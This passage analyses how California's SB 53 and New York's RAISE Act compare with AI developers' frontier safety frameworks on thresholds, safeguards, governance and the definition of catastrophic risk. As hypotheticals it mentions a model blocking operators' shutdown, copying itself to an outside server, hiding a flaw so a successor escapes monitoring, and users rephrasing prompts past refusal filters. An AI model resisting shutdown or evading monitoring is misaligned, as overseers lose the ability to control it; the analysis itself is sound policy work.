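| 6. "Revisiting and updating" the framework | OpenAI reviewed its framework annually; Anthropic kept a change log | Publish changes and the reasons for them | 12 of 12 | Taken over |
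| 7. "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set stricter security for more dangerous models | Use robust security controls for unreleased weights | 11 of 12 | Weakened |
| 8. "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" | Anthropic planned and rehearsed responses to some emergencies | No specific commitment | Not a common element | Mostly new |
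| 9. "Instituting internal governance practices" to ensure implementation | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | 10 of 12 | Weakened |
| 10. "Assessing and managing catastrophic risk" from internal use | OpenAI covered some models that it used only internally | No separate commitment | Not a common element | Mostly new |

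### Capability thresholds and tiers

OpenAI's framework had two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reached the High threshold if it gave novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reached the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help. Anthropic likewise distinguished between helping people with a basic technical education and helping a state weapons program. Meta's levels depended on how much a model helped someone carry out a specific attack scenario.

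SB 53 uses the same concept, and its note that thresholds may be "multiple-tiered" closely matches these frameworks. But the tiers are optional, so a developer could set a single threshold for each risk and still cover the topic.

SB 53 also requires less explanation than the companies promised in Seoul. There, they agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the act, a developer could arguably describe its approach without publishing any thresholds.

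Developers' own thresholds were often imprecise too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. SB 53 is weaker on thresholds than the best frameworks, but a company could meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard and outsiders could still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

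A numerical limit does not necessarily solve this problem. xAI required its deployed models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the test could check that figure, but it measures how often a model refuses, not how much the model could help an attacker who got around the refusals.

### Safeguards tied to thresholds

A threshold in a developer's framework determines what the company must do when a model reaches it. SB 53 keeps this link by requiring developers to base mitigations on the assessments in the previous topic. It does not require a developer to state in advance which safeguards go with which threshold, or how well they must work.

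Anthropic's framework was much more specific. When a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, Anthropic had to show that its defenses would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It had to map the likely attacks, use several layers of protection, and have people try to break through them. It also had to find and fix successful attacks quickly. OpenAI promised to choose a measure of effectiveness and a required standard for each safeguard.

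Suppose a company's only protection against biological misuse is a filter that blocks obvious questions about pathogens. Under Anthropic's policy, this filter would not have been enough if testers could consistently get dangerous help by rephrasing the questions. SB 53 has no corresponding test. The company would have to describe its approach to mitigations and follow it, but the act does not specify how many attacks a filter must stop.

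SB 53's approach to testing and safeguards is closer to developers' frameworks than SB 1047's was. The vetoed bill required both and held developers to a standard of reasonable care in each. SB 53 instead adopts the developers' sequence, in which the company assesses a capability against its own threshold and then chooses mitigations based on the result.

### Review before deployment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the existing thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a further assessment. Otherwise, the policy called for interim protections or, if those were inadequate, stronger restrictions, which could include deleting the weights.

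OpenAI's process gave managers more discretion. Its Safety Advisory Group could find that safeguards were insufficient and recommend better ones, but the chief executive or someone he chose made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk. Meta's framework barred it from releasing a model in its high-risk category unless it added safeguards that brought the risk down to moderate.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but does not require any particular decision. A company could conclude from this review that its safeguards were poor and still release the model, unless it had promised not to in its framework.

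This is the clearest case of SB 53 taking a procedure from developers without the rule that went with it. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's March count included conditions for halting deployment, and in Seoul the companies had promised to continue only if they judged the remaining risk to be below their thresholds. SB 1047 would have imposed such a limit by banning unreasonably risky releases, but SB 53 has none.

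The act's review is broader than most of these promises because it also covers a decision to use a model extensively inside the company.

### Security of model weights

SB 53's wording on security is closer to the Seoul commitments than to any developer's framework. In Seoul, companies promised "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" and said they would invest in protection against insiders. SB 53 covers practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The shared phrase makes some influence plausible, but it is short enough that two drafters could have chosen it independently.

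Protecting only unreleased weights makes sense for a company such as Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models. Securing the original file does little good once anyone can download a copy.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard listed the attackers that the company expected to keep out, including organized criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard also covered broad, untargeted attacks by state hackers, but not more sophisticated state attacks. Anthropic also planned independent tests of its defenses. OpenAI required six groups of practices, including access controls and audits, for models at the High threshold.

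Outsiders could learn from these standards which attacks a company did and did not expect to withstand. If a foreign intelligence agency had used a new technique to steal a model, Anthropic could have pointed out that its ASL-3 standard did not cover such an attack. Under SB 53, a developer could describe encryption, passwords and staff training in its framework without saying which attackers those measures were meant to stop.

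### Internal governance

Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose main job was to ensure that the company designed and implemented its policy effectively. Staff could report violations to that officer anonymously, and the board had to approve changes to the policy. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group to review evidence and advise management. Meta's framework was less specific; a leadership team decided whether to approve a model or ask for more work.

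SB 53 requires governance practices that ensure the developer carries out its framework, but it doesn't require a particular officer, a board vote or an internal audit. The companies had gone slightly further in Seoul, where they promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". SB 1047 would have required senior staff to take responsibility for compliance.

Requiring a named officer would have meant a real change for most companies. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive in charge of risk and found that only Anthropic described such a position in detail. The median score on this measure was zero, and seven of the twelve developers also scored zero for internal audits. A governance rule based on what most developers did would therefore have been weak, and most would have had to change to meet one based on Anthropic's practice.

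The anonymous reporting channel became a legal requirement, but the act places it in the whistleblower section rather than in the framework. Large frontier developers must give employees with safety responsibilities a way to report serious catastrophic risks anonymously within the company.

### Updating the framework

OpenAI promised to review its framework at least once a year, and SB 53 requires the same. Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect and to log them. But SB 53 gives developers up to 30 days to publish a material change, so a company could apparently start using a weaker framework before the public saw it.

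The annual review and the 30-day limit probably came from SB 1047, which included both. The requirement to justify changes was not in that bill, but it resembles the promise in Seoul to provide "transparency on this, including their reasons". This small addition could be valuable, because Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Without a log and a justification, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a safeguard because it learned the safeguard was unnecessary or because it was expensive.

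Under the updating topic, SB 53 also requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but the law does not set a numerical threshold. Developers already made similar judgments about when to repeat their tests. Anthropic, for example, counted a model as notably more capable after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods.

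### The remaining topics

SB 53's topic on standards is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the four frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned industry practices when describing their security, while the Seoul commitments, like SB 53, cover the assessment and reduction of risk in general. SB 53 does not name a standard that developers must adopt, so this topic will matter more if standards bodies produce useful tests for frontier models.

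SB 53's provision on outside assessment also resembles the Seoul text, since both let a company describe how it uses outside assessors without requiring it to use any. Developers had less influence on the provisions on incident response and internal use. Anthropic had promised to rehearse its response to stolen model weights and serious failures of its safeguards, and OpenAI's framework covered powerful agents that it used only internally. But these were individual companies' practices, and METR did not list either subject as a common element.

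### What the act leaves out

Several things that developers commonly promised have no counterpart in SB 53's ten topics. The most important is a commitment to stop training.

In March 2025, seven of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy required it to pause training if, for example, tests halfway through a training run showed that a model could help novices make a biological weapon and the company's security was too weak to prevent theft of the model. Training could resume once security was adequate. OpenAI's framework called for a halt when a model reached the Critical threshold, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Meta promised to stop development if a model would make a catastrophic attack possible and the company could not reduce that risk.

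SB 53 does not require a developer to halt development or to say when it would. Its provision on reviews covers decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively, which normally come after most of the training. METR's December comparison matches SB 53 to most of the common elements of developers' frameworks, but lists no clause in the law for halting development.

SB 53 also does not set how often developers must test their models, though it requires summaries of assessments when a new model comes out and regular summaries on internal use. Anthropic planned to consider a new comprehensive assessment after the fourfold increase described above, or after six months of improvements from further training and other methods. Microsoft promised to run an initial check on its most capable models at least every six months. A company that tests only a finished model could miss a danger that existed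 for months during development.

SB 53 also does not require companies to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it, so its text does not prevent a company from testing only the version that its customers will use. That version may refuse to discuss pathogens but still be able to give detailed information about them, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Anthropic therefore promised to test versions without the training that makes a model refuse, and OpenAI planned to use versions that almost never refused and to give them the best available tools. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's count had some commitment to bring out a model's full abilities.

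SB 53 also does not require a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. For example, a company that thinks a model becomes dangerous when it completes 50% of the steps in a test of weapons knowledge might strengthen its safeguards at 40%, in case the test misses something or the model improves before the next test. Anthropic's rule that a model should be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold had this purpose.

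A developer that chose to include any of these commitments in its framework would still have to keep them.

### What the legislature said about its sources

California's legislature openly acknowledged developers' influence. In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, it called their frameworks an industry best practice and found that policymakers can "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". It also credited the working group in its findings, which do not mention the Seoul commitments, the European Union or SB 1047.

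These findings are good evidence that lawmakers saw themselves as building on existing practice, but weaker evidence of where any particular clause came from. Lawmakers had a reason to emphasize the connection, since presenting the duty as something responsible companies already did made it harder for those companies to call it impractical.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective", but the law's framework requirement lets each developer choose its own thresholds, tests and level of detail, so two companies' reports on the same risk may be impossible to compare. The legislature also stated that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, but in SB 53 it is only a statement of intent.

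The term "frontier AI framework" is another possible sign that the laws borrowed from developers, but a weak one. Meta had already given its own document that name, but "frontier AI" was a common expression by 2025, and several companies' documents had "framework" in their titles.

### How much came from SB 1047

Wiener could have drawn most of SB 53's list from SB 1047 rather than from a company's framework. SB 1047 had some counterpart to nine of the ten topics, including safeguards, outside checks, cybersecurity, incident reporting, senior responsibility and the risks of internal use. The basic duty to write a document, publish it and act on it also came from SB 1047.

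The exception is capability thresholds, which the Assembly's privacy committee added to SB 53 partly because developers already used them. The link between thresholds and mitigations probably also came from developers' frameworks, since it is their central mechanism and was missing from SB 1047.

For the other topics, a match between SB 53 and a company's framework doesn't show which influenced the other. Wiener had already put annual reviews in his earlier bill, SB 1047, so he need not have taken them from OpenAI. But the reference to "responsible scaling" in his early outline suggests that developers influenced SB 1047 too, and some company practices may have reached SB 53 through it.

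### The EU Code of Practice as a possible source

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is another possible source. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it requires developers of the most powerful models to have a safety and security framework. The EU published the final version in July 2025, the same month Wiener added a similar duty to SB 53. Earlier drafts had been public since late 2024, so the timing does not rule out European influence on either the July or the September text of the bill.

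The contents make direct copying less likely. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares the Code with the American laws, adds that companies must estimate when they might develop models beyond their highest tier. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Signatories must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art and consider the model's risks throughout its life.

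SB 53 lacks most of the Code's distinctive requirements. The topics it shares with the Code, such as thresholds, mitigations, security and governance, were already in developers' frameworks or SB 1047. The Code may have reassured lawmakers that requiring safety frameworks was workable, but the texts give little reason to think the ten topics came from it.

SB 53 and the Code both set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents involving some kinds of harm, but California did not necessarily take it from Europe. Anthropic had proposed 15 days for SB 1047 in July 2024, a year before the EU finished the Code.

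### A shared origin

CSIS argues more broadly that American bills, the EU Code and companies' practices developed together between 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people and organizations worked on them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another drafting group and coauthored the California working group's report. The same few AI companies commented on the proposals, and some of the same civil society organizations took part in Europe and the United States.

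These connections show how ideas could have spread, but not who put any particular clause into SB 53. They are stronger between Europe and the California report than between either and the bill's text. The working group never recommended a mandatory framework, and on the evidence CSIS gives, the two people it names did not draft SB 53.

The documents better support CSIS's view. Google DeepMind's third framework, from late September 2025, says that the company will update it early if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy has been "materially undermined". The EU Code used both phrases two months earlier in its rule on updating reports about models, and Google DeepMind very probably took them from there. The framework came too late to affect SB 53, but it is evidence that influence also ran from regulators to a developer.

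Another reason SB 53 resembles developers' practice is that lawmakers dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duties for computing clusters, which companies had not adopted in their frameworks. CSIS observes that stricter state proposals have generally failed, while those closer to industry practice have become law. A bill can end up resembling a company's policy without anyone copying that policy, because opponents have removed everything else.

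The central idea came partly from outside the companies. The nonprofit METR says it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023, before Anthropic published the first one that September. Meta wrote its framework after promising to do so in Seoul, in a text that two governments announced and, CSIS thinks, had probably negotiated with the companies. By the time California required thresholds by law, the idea had passed from METR to developers, and through an international agreement to more developers.

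## Catastrophic risk in the statutes and risk categories in developers' frameworks

Most of the duties in SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Both laws define a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish summaries of their tests for these risks and report to the state on the risks from internal use of their models, and both laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that lied about a danger outside the definition, such as a model's ability to sway elections, would probably not violate that ban, though it might break other laws.

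AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's building, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with certain weapons, commits certain acts without human oversight, or evades control. The definition that takes effect in New York in January 2027, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has the same wording.

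### Risk, contribution and harm

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material". In other areas of law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, and a fact is material if it is important enough to affect a decision. Neither word refers to a specific probability, so two companies could both estimate a 1% chance of a disaster and disagree about whether that risk is material.

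The definition covers risk, so a developer must address a danger even if nobody has been hurt. It also covers every stage of a model's life. If thieves could copy a model's weights from a poorly guarded server and use them to build a weapon, that risk would come from the developer's storage of the model, even if the company had never released it.

A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being its main cause. A terrorist who makes a nerve agent is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that solved a chemical problem he was stuck on would have materially contributed to them. A model that only corrected the spelling in his notes would not have.

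The laws count deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 exceeds the casualty threshold. Summaries often leave out the injuries. In its synopsis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and CSIS also mentions only deaths. The omission matters because a chemical attack can injure far more people than it kills. But the laws don't define a serious injury, and people who spend one night in hospital for observation might not count.

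Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it should include buildings, machines, stolen money and perhaps destroyed data. Lost income is harder to classify. If a cyberattack closed a port for a week, repairs might cost $100 million while businesses lost $3 billion in trade. The attack would reach the threshold only if a court treated the lost trade as lost property.

### What the model has to do

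The harm must come from an incident involving one of three kinds of conduct.

The laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a person directs the whole attack. The laws do not explain what makes assistance expert-level. It could mean advice as good as a specialist's, or enough help for an amateur to achieve what a specialist could. A model that gives excellent answers an amateur could not put into practice might meet the first standard but not the second.

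The model might also carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Helping a person do these things does not count under this part of the definition. The list of crimes leaves out arson and vandalism, so a model that burned down a factory through robots it controlled might fall outside this part unless its actions were also a cyberattack or hurt people.

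Finally, the model might evade the control of its developer or user. This category covers harm that matches none of the listed crimes. For example, a model that ran part of a power grid and blocked its operators' attempts to shut it down could cause a blackout that killed more than 50 people. The laws don't define evasion, but the word suggests more than an ordinary malfunction, such as a crash.

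Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on the required scale. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing there, the developer would still have to consider whether a similar escape could foreseeably lead to such harm.

### What the laws exclude

Both laws exclude from catastrophic risk any risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a textbook's description of anthrax therefore adds no catastrophic risk, but one that combines fragments from forty papers into a working procedure probably could, because no public source contains the procedure in a similar form.

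Because the source cannot be another foundation model, a developer can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives them too. The vetoed SB 1047 was more lenient on this point. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill excluded information available from any source other than a covered model or its derivatives, and smaller AI models would have counted as such sources. But SB 1047 was stricter in requiring that an "ordinary person" be able to find the information reasonably easily. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act dropped that condition, so a developer could argue that a method in an obscure technical archive is public.

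The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 60 people, the risk of those deaths would not count as catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not mention state governments or foreign armies.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property damage.

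SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second version of the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models. An employee with safety responsibilities can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company's framework does not have to cover that model.

### How the definition changed

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed defined "critical harm" and, in separate provisions, prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of it. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain no such prohibition, so their definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer must assess, describe and report.

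| Element | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", without a number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial harm | At least $500 million in damage, adjusted for inflation; not an alternative for weapons | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding share value |
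| Number of incidents | More than one can count, including a "series of cyberattacks" | No stated limit | One |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Covered only as crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Attacks by the model on any target, with no meaningful human oversight |
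| Other crimes | A wide range, with limited human oversight | A wide range, with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Not listed as a harm | A subject for testing only | Listed |
| Other grave harms | Included if comparably severe | Left out | Left out |

SB 53's final definition is narrower than SB 1047's in most respects, but it adds loss of control and a casualty threshold. CSIS reports that the threshold was 100 until the final text lowered it to 50. This change widened the bill, although most of the September 2025 amendments narrowed it. An incident that seriously injured 80 people would fall below the threshold in New York's first text but above it in the final one.

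New York's first text, Senate Bill 6953-B, also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Read strictly, the second condition might have excluded most biological attacks, because a developer can foresee that someone might use its model for one but would rarely call it probable. The final definition has no such limit, though the chapter amendment, published by the New York State Senate, lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

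An early version of SB 1047 came closer to the way developers describe risk. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. Under this definition, a developer would have compared what people could do with and without the model, as companies do when they test for biological risks. The final bill replaced this concept with "critical harm".

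A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that New York narrowed California's provision on evading control. It describes the RAISE Act as covering a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This would make the definition circular, because a developer would need to know what a catastrophic risk was before deciding whether the model's behavior had increased one.

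The summary is wrong. Those words are in the definition of a critical safety incident, where they apply to a model that deceives its developer. They are not circular there, because the law defines catastrophic risk separately. Neither the chapter amendment nor New York's codified text applies them to evading control, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives that provision without them. New York and California have the same rule on evading control.

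### What developers track

Developers' frameworks organize risk by subject and then by how capable a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behavior. These are close to the subjects in the statutory definition. A minority also cover large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation, which the definition leaves out. In 2025, several developers added harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

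| Developer and version | Main risk categories | How it grades them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Capability thresholds, linked to AI Safety Levels |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated research | Recommended safeguards for each capability, and regular risk reports |
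| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels" for most categories |
| Meta, 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical |
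| xAI, 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Limits on scores in particular tests |

OpenAI set a model's risk level by the kind of threat it could help create, while Meta set it by how much the model helped with a particular attack. A model could therefore be "critical" at one company but not the other, even if both agreed on what it could do.

Anthropic's grading has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has chapters on industry-wide recommendations and risk reports, and an appendix with notes on AI Safety Levels.

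The statutory definition includes some risks that certain developers did not fully track. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put nuclear and radiological risks in its Research Categories, along with models that undermine safeguards or replicate themselves. OpenAI thought these could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Meta's 2025 framework had no category for nuclear weapons or loss of control. SB 53 requires both companies to address any of these risks that is foreseeable and material.

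### How much harm is enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prepare for "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are about 40 times the statutory threshold for deaths and injuries and 200 times the one for economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above SB 53's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

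The financial thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI counted economic damage, which can include lost trade and wages, while the statutes count only damage to or loss of property. The factor of 200 between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much the disasters differ in size.

The gap mattered less in practice than one might expect from these ratios. OpenAI used its definition of severe harm to decide which subjects to track, then judged models within each subject by their abilities. A model that helped novices make a known biological weapon would reach the High level even if the most likely attack would injure only 60 people. The gap had more effect on dangers whose worst plausible outcome was a few hundred deaths, because OpenAI might never have tracked them.

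OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses figures very close to the law's. The risks it covers include contributing to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

The passage mentions fatalities but not serious injuries, which the statutes count equally. Because it introduces the figures with "including", OpenAI could still treat an incident with 60 serious injuries and no deaths as a covered risk. But a reader who took the figures as the threshold would think the framework excluded such an incident, even though the law could cover it.

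Meta described severity in words. Stelling and colleagues quote a definition under which a catastrophic outcome has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". This wording leaves room for judgment about unusual cases, but outsiders cannot tell whether 60 injuries or 6,000 would meet the definition.

### Abilities and outcomes

Developers' frameworks mostly define their risk categories by what a model can do, such as help a novice make a pathogen, while the statutes define catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. This difference matters more than the number of deaths, because a company can test a model's abilities before release but has to estimate the harm from assumptions about how people will use the model.

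Suppose 20 people a year try to make a certain biological weapon, and any success would seriously injure more than 50 people. Without a model's help, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so the chance of at least one success in a year is about 0.2%. With the model's help, each person's chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one success in a year rises to about 2%.

A test of the model's abilities could show, at best, that the model improves each person's chances tenfold. To decide whether the risk is material, the company also needs to know how many people are trying, how many of them would use this model, and how much damage they could do. If only one person a year made the attempt, the same tenfold improvement would raise the yearly chance from 0.01% to 0.1%. The risk would then be about one-twentieth of that in the earlier example, even though the model's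 ability would be the same.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines the catastrophic outcome, and each company decides which capabilities might lead to it. Two companies could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same danger if they make different assumptions about attackers.

Meta's framework was closer to the statutes than most because it began with outcomes. Its staff first identified catastrophes to prevent, then worked out the paths that could lead to them, and set thresholds according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of those paths. To count as plausible, an outcome needed at least one scenario that Meta could simulate. This approach makes the assumptions easier to examine, but a company that overlooks an outcome at the start may never test for the abilities that could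 cause it.

A developer's threshold can also apply to a model that has never been released and has no realistic path to causing harm, because the threshold depends on what the model is able to do, whether or not anyone uses that ability. The statutes define catastrophic risk by outcomes, which have to result from someone's actions, so the same model poses a catastrophic risk under them only if harm is foreseeable, perhaps through theft or the company's own use.

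### Six hard cases

The following cases show where the statutes, their earlier texts and developers' frameworks differ. Each case assumes that the harm was foreseeable and that the model contributed materially to it. For the statutes, the question is whether the risk of such an event is a catastrophic risk; for the earlier texts, whether the event would have been a critical harm; and for the frameworks, whether they tracked the model ability that contributed to it.

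| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate pathogen release seriously injures 60 people | Unclear | No | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Yes, in all five |
| A person steers a $2 billion cyberattack | Yes, against critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes, in most |
| A model automates AI research | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
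| A model manipulates millions of voters | Probably not | No | No | Yes, at Google DeepMind |
| An autonomous cyberattack causes $200 million in damage and a $3 billion fall in share value | Possibly | Possibly | No | Depends on the model's cyber abilities |
| Thirty autonomous attacks cause $50 million in damage each | Probably | Probably | Only if they form a single incident | Depends on the model's cyber abilities |

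**A pathogen release that injures 60 people** would count under the final laws if more than 50 of the injuries were serious, since the weapons provision covers attacks carried out by a human. It would not have counted under New York's first text, which required 100. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether 60 injuries were "mass casualties". In developers' frameworks, a model's ability to help with such an attack would count whether the attack injured 45 people or 60.

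Suppose a criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion worth of property. The criminal chooses the targets, reads the model's plans and approves every step. Because the criminal supervised the model throughout, it did not act without meaningful oversight, and the final laws exclude the attack. They would include an attack that did just over $1 billion in damage if the model had acted alone. SB 1047 would have covered the criminal's attack if it hit critical infrastructure, because under that bill it was enough for the model to provide precise instructions.

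Whether a person meaningfully supervised an attack depends largely on how closely they were involved. If a criminal told a model to rob a bank and then left it unattended, a court could well find that nobody had meaningfully supervised the attack. The laws do not settle whether approving steps without understanding them counts as meaningful oversight.

It would be a strained reading to say that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards has evaded its developer's control, because the user has defeated the safeguards and the model is doing what the user wants. That reading would bring many attacks by human criminals into the definition, and it would make the words about meaningful human oversight almost pointless for cyberattacks.

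Developers' frameworks defined cyber risk differently from the statutes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta tracked cyber abilities that could help human attackers as well as those a model might use alone. Of the five, only Anthropic's May 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyber operations, though it kept them under review.

**Automated AI research.** A model that does the work of a team of AI researchers does not harm anyone by that work alone, and research is not among the kinds of conduct the statutes list. Three of the five developers tracked this ability because it could produce other dangerous abilities before safeguards for them were ready. The testing rules in SB 1047 and the first text of New York's bill partly reflected that concern, but the final laws dropped those rules.

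A developer may still have to address automated research if that research could foreseeably lead to a listed outcome. For example, a model that wrote the code for its successor might hide a flaw that let the successor escape monitoring. The framework's section on internal use must cover catastrophic risk from models that get around oversight, but the developer would have to show only how it manages that risk, not how it limits automated research in general.

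**Mass manipulation.** If a model's messages changed millions of votes, they could do grave harm without causing any death, injury or damage to property. Even a riot that killed 60 people would not obviously count as a catastrophe, because incitement is not one of the listed crimes. A fraud could count if the model ran it without oversight and stole more than $1 billion in one incident, since the list includes theft by false pretense. SB 1047 covered other grave harms to public safety and security, but a court might not have considered a distorted election comparable to mass casualties.

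Developers disagreed about whether their frameworks should cover manipulation. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025 and said it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

If an autonomous attack does $200 million in damage to a company and its shares then lose $3 billion in value as investors sell, the final laws count only the $200 million, which is well below the threshold. The earlier texts did not exclude lost share value, so it might have counted. The exclusion is sensible because share prices can fall on rumors and recover the next day. It would not apply if the model stole $3 billion worth of shares, because the owners would lose the shares themselves.

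Thirty copies of a model might each attack a different hospital and cause $50 million in damage, for a total of $1.5 billion. Under the final laws, whether this crosses the $1 billion threshold depends on whether the attacks count as one incident, and the laws don't define an incident. A court might well treat them as one if a single instruction set them all off on the same night, but probably not if they took place over a year and exploited different weaknesses.

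The single-incident rule also applies to injuries. If a model contributed to ten unrelated attacks that each killed 40 people, no single incident would reach the threshold, despite 400 deaths in total. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by expressly including a series of cyberattacks. Developers' capability thresholds mostly avoid it too, because a model that can carry out one such attack can usually carry out others.

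### Too narrow or too speculative

CSIS's comparison supports the criticism that the definition is too narrow. It found that the EU's rules, which address large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, cover more kinds of risk than any American state law. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes a single death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious environmental harm. A chemical leak that killed ten people and poisoned a river could meet that definition but fall well below the American threshold.

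A reasonable reply is that the state laws target a small class of extreme events and leave the rest to other laws, which already prohibit fraud, hacking and discrimination. With a longer list of risks, developers would also test for each one less thoroughly, and a model's threat to fundamental rights would be harder to measure than its ability to help someone make a known pathogen.

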